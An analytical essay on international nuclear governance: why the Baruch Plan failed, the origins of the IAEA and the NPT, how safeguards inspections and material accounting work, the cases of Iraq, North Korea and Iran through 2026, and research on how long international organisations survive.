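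On 31 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because a Soviet veto was certain in the Security Council. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, the Council sent the subject back to the Commission, which reported a stalemate in May 1948, and the talks stopped in November 1949. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb that August.

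### Was there ever a chance?

One explanation is that Stalin wanted the bomb and would not have accepted any plan that denied it to him. He started a crash programme in August 1945, the month of Hiroshima. Forty years later Gromyko was "certain" that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. A retired diplomat's recollection is not strong evidence by itself, but it fits what the Soviet government did. The Wilson Center documents show that Stalin and Molotov edited their proposals carefully, but they would have done so whether the proposals were propaganda or a real attempt to negotiate.

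Another explanation puts more weight on the American terms. Oppenheimer called Baruch's plan a negotiating position and thought the United States should have approached Soviet leaders directly instead of through a UN commission. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Baruch's team preferred no agreement to a compromise because they expected the United States to lead in atomic weapons for decades. Milder terms might have kept the talks going. But even the original Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have put foreign engineers all over the Soviet Union while the United States kept its bombs until the last stage, and it is hard to imagine Stalin agreeing to that.

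Better diplomacy could not have removed another difficulty. To feel safe, the Americans needed to know where the Soviet atomic plants were, and anyone who knew their location could bomb them. Soviet leaders had reason to worry about this, because several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and former pacifist, argued for threatening war.

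Secrecy made matters worse by shielding a bad estimate from criticism. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually told people that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. It took four. His estimate relied partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's best uranium ore, so hardly anyone could question it. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected a much shorter monopoly, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point openly. Truman believed Groves, and expecting a twenty-year monopoly gave him little reason to make painful concessions at the start.

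The same secrecy hid how small the American arsenal was. In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan that called for 196 atomic bombs. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him the number in 1947. If he had known a year earlier, he might have asked for less in return for giving up so few bombs, or he might have ordered more.

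Another reason was the lack of trust between the United States and the Soviet Union. In February 1946, newspapers reported that Soviet spies in Canada and the United States had sought atomic information, and support for sharing control fell among politicians and the public. Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran past their withdrawal deadline. American diplomats in Moscow were advising Washington that cooperation would not work.

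Zaidi and Dafoe's most useful finding is that support for international control was wide, but little of it was firm. Byrnes came to support it after finding that the bomb did not help him negotiate with the Soviet Union. He also wanted to keep atomic policy inside his own department. Truman committed himself partly because the public expected it, and lost interest by the middle of 1946. In a September 1945 poll, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. The next month, 67% wanted the main powers to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17% supported control through the Security Council. Ten months after Hiroshima, and a week after Baruch's speech, The Spectator (1946) was already concerned with how to keep the subject before the public. By 1947 even Oppenheimer was asking the American delegation to withdraw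 from the talks.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several of these causes would each have been enough alone. They think that clearer policymaking would not have saved the plan, and that success would have required something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945. Hindsight can make a failure look inevitable, and they warn that historians know far more about the American side than the Soviet one. Still, their conclusion seems right about the plan that was proposed, though it is less certain that every smaller agreement was impossible.

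The failure to agree on international control after Hiroshima suggests that a catastrophe and a good plan are not enough. Two bombs had destroyed two cities, and governments had one of the most carefully reasoned proposals in the history of arms control. In Kingdon's terms, they had a recognised problem and a ready solution but lacked the political conditions to adopt it. When the same governments were designing the UN in 1944, they still needed one another to defeat Germany and Japan. By 1946 they had no common enemy, and the new plan required each of them to give up much more than the Charter had.

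It also mattered that the victims lived in Japan, which had no say in the negotiations. The American government saw the bomb as a weapon that had just helped to win a war. Stalin learned from Hiroshima, in Levy's sense of the word, that the Soviet Union needed a bomb quickly.

### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA

By the end of 1953 international control was no longer practical. Britain had tested a bomb, the United States had exploded a hydrogen device hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and no survey could have accounted for all the uranium and plutonium that governments had already produced. On 8 December, at the UN General Assembly, President Eisenhower proposed a smaller plan, which became known as Atoms for Peace. Governments would hand some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming.

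Fear of nuclear war was certainly among Eisenhower's reasons, and much of the speech was about it. He also saw an advantage for the United States, noting in his diary that it could give two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. The programme could also bring in business. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors and made it easier to export nuclear technology. Britain and the Soviet Union were also looking for customers at the time.

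The Soviet government was wary. Molotov pointed out to the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles that power reactors make plutonium, so helping countries build them would spread the means of making bombs. He was right, and the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had said the same in 1946. But American help was going to reach other countries whether or not Moscow approved, and by 1956 the Soviet Union was helping to draft the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency. India and other countries that hoped to receive reactors fought to limit the agency's controls, which they saw as a new kind of colonial supervision. A conference in New York approved the statute in October 1956, and the agency came into being in July 1957.

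Summerscales calls the IAEA a weaker version of the authority that Baruch had proposed, and it is far weaker. The IAEA owns no mines and runs no power stations, and its statute did not restrict existing arsenals. The agency could apply safeguards only to projects that it assisted or that governments chose to submit. Safeguards are the accounting and inspection meant to show that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Even the fuel bank at the centre of Eisenhower's speech came to little, because the United States preferred to supply friendly countries directly.

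So the founders of the IAEA adopted the system of national ownership and international inspection that the consultants had rejected. They could agree on it because it took nothing away from the countries that had bombs and offered something to those that wanted reactors. Fear helped put the subject on the agenda, but commercial and superpower interests did more to shape the agency.

### The Cuban missile crisis

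The agreements of 1963 followed the Cuban missile crisis, which is probably the clearest example of a warning shot in the nuclear age. In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for about two weeks the two governments were closer to nuclear war than at any time before or since. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles after Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

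The hotline was a direct result of the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, one of Khrushchev's most important letters took about twelve hours to reach Washington in readable form, and both leaders broadcast some messages over the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to link Washington and Moscow by teleprinter. American diplomats had suggested better communications in April 1962, before the crisis, so this was another solution prepared in advance. It was also easy to agree on, because it cost very little, took no weapons away from either side and needed no inspectors.

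Pressure for a test ban grew after March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash and one of the crew died. Protests against fallout spread, and the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Talks began in 1958 but stalled over underground explosions. The instruments of the time could not always distinguish these from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. After the missile crisis Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, but the Americans insisted on at least seven.

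The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. It allowed underground tests to continue, because the negotiators had dropped the part of the ban that needed inspectors. This avoided the disagreement over foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, which had helped to defeat international control in 1946 and was still unresolved.

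In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union turned down a test ban treaty offered by the United States and Britain. Less than a year later it accepted one with much the same limits. The crisis is the most obvious reason for the change, but Khrushchev's quarrel with China also came to a head in the summer of 1963, and both he and Kennedy hoped that a test ban would make it harder for China to get a bomb. Fear of war probably made the two leaders more willing to deal, and fear of fallout made a ban on tests in the air popular. Neither government gave up much, since both went on developing new weapons through underground tests, and France and China refused to sign.

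### The bargain of the NPT

Governments negotiated the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons largely in response to a forecast that more countries would get the bomb, supported by one or two unwelcome surprises, rather than in response to a single disaster. Kutchesfahani (2018), in *The NPT at 50*, traces the treaty to an Irish initiative at the UN in 1959, when only three countries had tested a bomb. France tested one in 1960. Kennedy warned in 1963 that some twenty more countries might follow within about a decade, and in October 1964 China became the fifth nuclear power.

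The superpowers wanted the treaty out of self-interest, since each was safer and more influential if its rivals and its own allies had no bombs. The Soviet Union worried most about West Germany. For several years the United States had been promoting a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from different NATO countries, including West Germany, and the Soviet Union would not sign anything that allowed it. After the United States dropped the idea, the two governments could work together, and in August 1967 they submitted identical drafts.

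Commerce shaped the treaty's provisions on safeguards and peaceful nuclear technology as much as fear did. Both drafts left the article on safeguards blank. West Germany, Italy and Japan had growing nuclear industries, and they feared that inspectors would slow their companies down or pass secrets to competitors in countries that were not inspected. To reassure them, the United States and Britain offered in December 1967 to open their own civilian plants to the IAEA. Countries without nuclear weapons also secured an article on their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

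The countries without nuclear weapons wanted disarmament in return for promising not to build them. India and Sweden asked for a package that would include a freeze on the production of nuclear weapons, and Romania wanted specific steps towards disarmament. The superpowers refused. Mexico then suggested an obligation to "pursue negotiations in good faith", which became part of Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kutchesfahani points out that the article has no timetable and nobody to check on progress, and that the treaty might never have been finished if the countries without nuclear weapons had insisted on either. Those countries also failed to get a guarantee in the treaty against nuclear attack.

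The Argentine ambassador José María Ruda called the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed". Most governments still joined in the years that followed. A country with no realistic plan to build a bomb gave up little by joining, and the treaty put some limit on its neighbours. France and China, which the treaty recognised as nuclear powers, stayed out until 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined.

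## How do nuclear inspections work, and have they slowed the spread of weapons?

Under the NPT, every member without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA check all its nuclear material. Each government keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors visit to see whether the accounts are accurate. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises are exempt, although each has voluntarily opened some civilian plants to inspectors.

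The Acheson–Lilienthal report rejected this arrangement in 1946, partly because inspectors might not be able to make sure none of the material went missing. This concern proved correct for large plutonium plants. But inspectors have caught governments cheating, and far fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than people feared in the 1960s.

### From declaration to the Security Council

As the IAEA's *Safeguards Basics* explains, a government first declares what nuclear material it has, how much, where, and for what purpose. It also supplies the design of each nuclear plant. Inspectors compare the design with the actual building, because an extra pipe or room could be used to remove material.

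Each plant then records everything that enters and leaves. About once a year the operator takes stock, and inspectors check the result. At most reactors this is simple, because the fuel comes in separate assemblies that inspectors can count. Plants that handle liquids or powders are much harder to check, since some material sticks to the equipment or leaves with the waste, and every measurement has some error.

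Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. A seal can't stop anyone from opening a container, but a broken one shows that somebody may have. If the seals and recordings are intact, inspectors don't have to measure everything again. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge", and it is difficult to recover once lost.

Inspectors count and weigh items, use radiation detectors and send small samples to a laboratory, according to the IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities*. They may also collect traces of material from around the plant, which can reveal work the government has not declared. Inspectors seldom arrive unannounced. The standard agreement, which Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) reproduces in its teaching slides, entitles governments to at least 24 hours' notice of some routine inspections and a week's notice of the others.

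In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

If a government leaves serious questions unanswered, the IAEA's director general reports this to the Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 member countries. The Board can vote that the country is not complying with its agreement and report it to the UN Security Council. The IAEA can punish a country only by cutting off its own help. Sanctions are up to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto them.

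### How much plutonium could go missing?

To help inspectors judge how large a loss matters, the IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg. That is more than a finished bomb needs to contain, because it allows for losses in manufacturing (the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg).

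The IAEA also estimates how long a well-prepared country would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. The faster a country could do this, the sooner inspectors need to notice that material is missing. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the standard detection deadlines in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005).

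| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Deadline for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | About a week to three weeks | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | About a week to three weeks | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | One to three months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three to twelve months | One year |

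The accounts for each plant come down to one equation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships out 7,950 kg and finds 510 kg when it takes stock. Then 40 kg, or five significant quantities, is unaccounted for (500 + 8,000 − 7,950 − 510 = 40).

A gap of 40 kg could easily arise when nobody has taken any plutonium. The IAEA expects an error of about 1% in the yearly balance of a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, 1% is 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities and twice the size of the gap.

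Inspectors could raise an alarm whenever the gap exceeded a set threshold, but the threshold would have to be very high. To limit false alarms to one year in twenty, they would need to set it at 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg. Someone would then have to take about 263 kg before the alarm had a 95% chance of going off. If someone took 8 kg over the year, the chance would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nothing were taken.

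Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did much the same calculation in 1990 for Rokkasho, a large reprocessing plant in Japan, and got 246 kg. Lyman points out that the IAEA later dropped the relaxed accounting standard behind this figure, and he suspects that the standard was embarrassing.

Some real gaps in plutonium accounts have taken years to explain. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994. Most of it had apparently stuck to the equipment. The operator refused to cut the equipment open until a campaign group made the gap public. It then spent $100 million to recover the plutonium and replace the equipment.

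In 2003, Japan admitted that a reprocessing plant at the same site had measured 206 kg less plutonium than it should have received since 1977. According to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003), the government then explained all but 59 kg, saying most of the rest had gone into liquid waste or decayed. The IAEA accepted this. Lyman doubts that anyone could know the figures so precisely.

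At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing some 190 kg of plutonium over several months before the plant's material accountants became the first to notice that something was wrong. Material accounting can detect a large loss, but it can be slow.

Nobody has shown that plutonium from any of these plants went into a bomb. The alarm calculation leaves out the cameras, radiation detectors and staff that a thief would have to get past. Among countries without nuclear weapons, only Japan has built reprocessing plants of this size, so very few places have accounting errors this large. Most governments that wanted a bomb have found it easier to build a separate, secret plant.

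### What Iraq hid

Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites it declared. They missed a large weapons programme elsewhere, which the outside world discovered only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, reviews Iraq's case in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. Iraq had a weapon design and about 36 kg of weapons-grade uranium, and some experts think it was less than a year from a test. The IAEA already knew about the uranium, which was reactor fuel from abroad, but its inspectors had missed the plants Iraq was building to make weapons-grade uranium itself.

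The inspectors had mainly checked whether countries' declarations were correct. They had done much less to find out whether the declarations were complete, so they could easily miss anything a country had left out.

Between 1991 and 1993 the IAEA's Board confirmed that the agency had the right and the duty to look for undeclared material. In 1993 the staff began a programme of reforms. They could introduce some under existing agreements, but others needed new legal powers, so in 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol for countries to sign.

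A country that accepts the protocol tells the IAEA about more of its nuclear work, including research that doesn't use nuclear material, and lets inspectors visit more places. It also reports exports of certain equipment and materials, such as very pure graphite for reactors. If one country reports selling such graphite and the buyer has declared no reactor that needs it, the IAEA has a reason to ask questions.

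NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* mentions two causes besides Iraq: North Korea's false declarations and South Africa's announcement that it had secretly built bombs and then dismantled them.

These reforms are good evidence that governments can improve an institution without a nuclear catastrophe. Iraq had not finished a bomb, and the discovery was frightening mainly because of what might have happened. The IAEA already had staff who could work out a remedy and a Board that could approve it. But it took a war over Kuwait to reveal the programme. If Iraq had not invaded in 1990, inspectors might have learned of it only when Iraq tested a bomb.

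The remedy, the Additional Protocol, was also voluntary. By June 2025 it was in force in 144 of the 191 states that had safeguards agreements, the IAEA reported. Even where inspectors have the extra powers, they often can't vouch for a whole country. For 2024, the IAEA reported that it could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 countries that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. For 61 others it could vouch only for the material they had declared.

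Syria was one of the countries without a protocol. The IAEA largely missed a reactor that Syria was building in the desert until Israel bombed it in 2007. The inspectors did better in Iraq. They returned there in late 2002 and correctly found no sign of an active nuclear weapons programme, but the United States still invaded.

### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. They soon found that their samples did not match its account of how much plutonium it had made. When the IAEA asked to see two sites it suspected of hiding nuclear waste, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

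A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium plants and put inspectors there. The deal collapsed in late 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

Inspectors found the problem early in North Korea, which they had failed to do in Iraq. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, more than three years before the country's first nuclear test, but the Council imposed no sanctions until after the test. China feared a collapse on its border, and a military attack would have risked North Korea shelling Seoul, the South Korean capital, which its artillery could already reach.

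Governments gave inspectors new powers to search after Iraq, but they made no comparable change after North Korea. Article X of the NPT still lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Better inspections can make cheating harder to hide, but they can't do much to stop a government that is willing to be caught.

CSIS notes that no country has successfully built nuclear weapons while under the NPT and its inspections. North Korea, the only country to have left the treaty, evidently thought it worth leaving before it tested a weapon.

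### Did the treaty restrain anyone?

Kennedy's 1963 forecast of perhaps 15 to 25 nuclear powers did not come true. Four countries had nuclear weapons then, and nine have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs and gave them up.

This comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the NPT slowed the spread of weapons. Kennedy's warning may have been too gloomy. Bombs are expensive, and many countries that could build them live under an ally's protection. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons programmes in the 1970s, and it might have done so without a treaty.

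CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes the most careful attempt to separate the treaty's effect from other influences, a 2016 study by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. They reviewed 13 earlier statistical studies. Six found that treaty members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and the other seven found mixed results or no clear connection.

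A simple comparison of treaty members and non-members is misleading because governments choose whether to join. Suppose 80 out of 100 countries have no interest in a bomb, and the other 20 each have a 10% chance of starting a weapons programme in any year. If 76 of the uninterested countries and four of the interested ones join the treaty, and joining changes nobody's behaviour, the average yearly chance is 0.5% among the 80 members and 8% among the 20 non-members. The treaty would then look effective even though it had no effect.

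Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to solve this by comparing similar countries. For each country in each year, they used measurable factors to estimate how likely it was to have joined the treaty by then. They then paired members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons.

The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year is 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members. If those chances stayed constant for a decade, about 11% of members and half of non-members would start a programme.

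The method can match countries only on what researchers can observe. A government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it, so two countries that look alike in the data may have very different intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge this and calculated that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result, but a smaller one could still have exaggerated it. There have also been few weapons programmes, so moving a few start or end dates can change the findings, and historians disagree about some of those dates.

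The Non-Proliferation Treaty helps to slow the spread of weapons, although sceptics such as Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, have argued that it is an effect of nonproliferation and not a cause of it. A leader who wants a bomb may inherit a treaty that an earlier leader signed. Leaving it would reveal the plan to the world, and staying in would mean hiding the work from inspectors. Companies that run nuclear power stations also have a reason to oppose a weapons programme, since they could lose access to foreign fuel and equipment.

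So membership has probably restrained some governments, though perhaps by less than the sixfold difference Fuhrmann and Lupu found. Their study doesn't show how much of the effect comes from inspections. Members might hold back because they expect inspectors to catch them, because they trust their neighbours more, or because joining made it easier to buy reactors. The best evidence for inspections themselves comes from particular cases. In North Korea and Iran, inspectors gave other governments information they would otherwise have lacked, and in Libya they checked that the government had given up the programme it admitted to in 2003.

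### Iran since June 2025

Iran is the hardest current test of the inspection system. In 2002 an opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites, and from 2003 the IAEA published detailed reports of its inspectors' findings. The agency's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and then imposed sanctions, with Russia and China voting in favour. A deal in 2015 limited the programme and allowed more inspections, but the United States left it in 2018, and Iran later went well beyond the limits.

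On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) notes that Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day. The United States joined the twelve-day war and also bombed nuclear sites. Israel must have planned the attack well before the vote, but Iran saw the two as connected and suspended cooperation with the IAEA later that month.

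Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025 (IAEA (2025)). They have not entered the bombed sites since the attacks. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day.

An interim accord in June seemed to offer inspectors a way back. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported that Grossi believed the accord gave them access and wanted to check first whether their seals were still intact. But an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said two days earlier that there were no plans to let inspectors in, and they did not get into the bombed sites.

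On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Twenty-three countries voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) judged sanctions unlikely because Russia and China could veto them. Eight days later the two countries vetoed the Iran sanctions panel. They had helped enforce the Board's decision in 2006, so the change owes more to relations among the great powers than to the inspection rules.

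Most of the concern is about Iran's uranium. The IAEA estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, close to the 90% typical of weapons. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should check such material every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), and they have now missed about seventeen checks in a row. The IAEA also doesn't know exactly where a new enrichment plant at Isfahan is, or whether it contains any uranium. Its inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the bombing began.

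In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, and suggested that Iran readmit inspectors gradually (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). When the Board met the following week, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Grossi said that inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the previous quarter.

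Iran says it can't discuss inspections while the American president is threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again. It also says safe access to the damaged sites is physically impossible. The Western governments reply that Grossi sees no technical obstacle. Iran remains in the NPT and says it will resume full inspections when conditions allow.

Iran's excuse about physical damage is rather weak, since it could at least report what happened to the uranium. Its fear of another attack, which Soviet leaders shared in 1946, is easier to understand. Other governments learn from an inspection report what a country has and where, so a government that expects to be bombed will be reluctant to provide that information. Other countries may draw the same lesson, especially since North Korea threw its inspectors out and nobody has bombed it.

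The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running. But inspectors, who knew how much enriched uranium Iran had declared before the war, have since lost track of it. If they return, they will have to measure whatever is left and work out whether the rest is buried, destroyed or hidden.

Syria shows that a country can sometimes repair its relations with the IAEA, though in this case it took a change of government. The Board found Syria in breach in 2011 over the bombed desert reactor. It took the case off its agenda in September 2026, less than two years after rebels overthrew the government that had built the reactor, according to SANA's *Syria says IAEA decision closes 15-year safeguards file* (2026).

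### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members normally meet every five years to review the treaty. They try to adopt a final document by consensus, so any one government can block it. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to end without one. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia did so in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops had occupied.

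Disagreement over Iran was the main reason the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not adopt a final document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no way to satisfy both countries and did not put the document to a decision.

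The draft had become much weaker by then. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), early versions called for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in February 2026. They also mentioned the urgency of disarmament and criticised the expansion of arsenals. Later versions dropped all three points. Flatoff and Kimball say that the five recognised nuclear powers, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament.

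Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls this weakening a serious problem, along with the quarrel over Iran. Countries without nuclear weapons may decide that the nuclear powers no longer mean to keep their promise of disarmament talks. The worry is reasonable, although those countries have complained about the promise since 1968 and nearly all of them have stayed in the treaty. Chatham House also notes that in 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union helped a review conference reach consensus, even though their arsenals were near their peak and Israel had bombed an inspected reactor in Iraq four years earlier.

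A failed conference doesn't change anyone's legal duties. The NPT has 191 parties, members agreed in 1995 to extend it indefinitely, and inspections continue under separate agreements with each country. Conferences in 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without a final document. But the members have gone sixteen years without agreeing on how to strengthen the treaty, and their next review conference is in 2031.

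## How long do international organisations last?

The NPT has been in force since 1970, even though its members often fail to agree on anything new. Political scientists used to think international bodies were at least as durable. Replacing one takes years of negotiation, and its staff have good reason to keep it going. In 1998 the British scholar Susan Strange wrote an essay on why international organisations never die.

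*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) covers 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and half of them ended within two decades of their founding.

The average of 23 years leaves out organisations that still exist, so it isn't a life expectancy. In *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, Debre and Dijkstra (2020) put the median lifetime at about 65 years in a sample of 150 organisations. Old age alone doesn't end organisations either. Of the 24 founded before 1900, 11 were still working in 2015.

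### How they end

| How the organisation ended | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Succession: a new organisation takes over some or all of its work | 61 | League of Nations, 1946 |
| Dissolution: the members agree to close it | 58 | Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, 1991 |
| Desuetude: it shows no activity for more than ten years | 48 | Conference of Independent African States, after 1963 |
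| Merger or absorption: it joins another organisation | 40 | Two European space bodies that became the European Space Agency, 1975 |
| Expiry: its founding treaty runs out | 4 | European Coal and Steel Community, 2002 |
| Unknown | 6 | |

These add up to 217, one short of Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's total. Nearly half are successions or mergers, after which another body usually carried on at least some of the work. In *The Death of Major International Organizations*, Dijkstra and Debre (2022) do not count organisations that others replaced or absorbed, and they find a death rate of 26%.

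### Which kinds survive

To find out what helps an organisation last, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used a Cox proportional hazards model, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. The hazard is the chance that an organisation that has reached a given age will die in the next year. The model assumes that

hazard = baseline hazard at that age × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …),

where each *x* is a feature of the organisation, such as its number of members, and each *b* measures how much that feature matters. For European organisations, compared with global ones, *b* is 1.975. Since e^1.975 is about 7, their hazard is about seven times as high.

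The sevenfold increase in hazard, taken alone, overstates how fragile regional organisations are. Limiting membership to one region, as regional bodies usually do, is a separate variable in the model and lowers the hazard by about 95%, which more than cancels the increase. But regional bodies also tend to have fewer members, which raises their hazard, since each additional member lowers it by about 3%. It isn't clear how much of that protection comes from the members themselves, because successful organisations also attract members and failing ones lose them. In the raw figures, 41% of regional organisations died, compared with 28% of global ones.

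Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also concludes that organisations with broad tasks live longer, because they can do something else when demand for one activity falls. The evidence is rather weak. General-purpose organisations were less than half as likely as economic ones to end at any given time, but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A separate measure of how many issues an organisation covers suggests the opposite. Several of the oldest surviving organisations, such as the Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, also have one narrow job.

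Security organisations had about an 80% higher risk of ending at any given time than economic organisations, while technical and scientific bodies had less than half the risk of economic ones. These figures count succession and merger as survival. Governments still need common postal rules after a war, but an alliance may have lost its enemy or half its members.

The share of international organisations that ceased to exist in each decade has risen and fallen. It was 19% in the 1910s, 18% in the 1920s, 25% in the 1930s and 29% in the 1940s. It fell to 5% in the 1980s and rose to 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 16 had gone by 1929, including nine of the 12 European ones but only four of the 25 global ones.

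Governments founded many new organisations just after the world wars, including the League and the UN, but the wars also destroyed much of what already existed. Any account that credits the wars with building institutions should subtract these losses. In a follow-up study, *What Kills International Organisations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that outside shocks were a leading immediate cause of death, especially for organisations that were new or had few members.

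### Does size protect an organisation?

Dijkstra and Debre point out that counting all organisations equally gives the International Wool Study Group the same weight as the League of Nations. They call an organisation major if it has ever had half of the world's states as members, strong powers such as a court, or at least 50 staff. By this definition, 10% of major organisations had died, compared with 33% of minor ones.

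Dijkstra and Debre then checked the records and listed 21 major organisations that had died. Their notes show that such data are rough. One of the 21, a commission that protects the river Moselle from pollution, still has a working secretariat in Trier, Germany.

Eleven organisations met all three conditions for being major, and none had died. But eleven is too few to show that the risk is low. Even if each had faced a 24% risk of dying by now, there would be a 5% chance that all eleven had survived. The League of Nations had more than half of the world's states as members and well over 50 staff, but it is not among the eleven because the data contain no score for its powers. If it also counts as major, one of twelve such organisations has died.

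Debre and Dijkstra found that secretariat size was the best predictor of survival. Organisations with more than 50 staff had a hazard of dying roughly 80 to 90% lower than smaller ones, depending on the period. Only four of the large organisations in the sample died: the League, the commission that oversaw the Allied occupation of the Rhineland, Comecon (the Soviet bloc's economic organisation) and a bureau for computing. Flexible treaties and fighting between members made no clear difference to survival, although the measure of fighting does not separate world wars from smaller conflicts.

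A large staff can look for new tasks, help members compromise, and find other sources of money. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency campaigned for other governments to give more, and it kept going.

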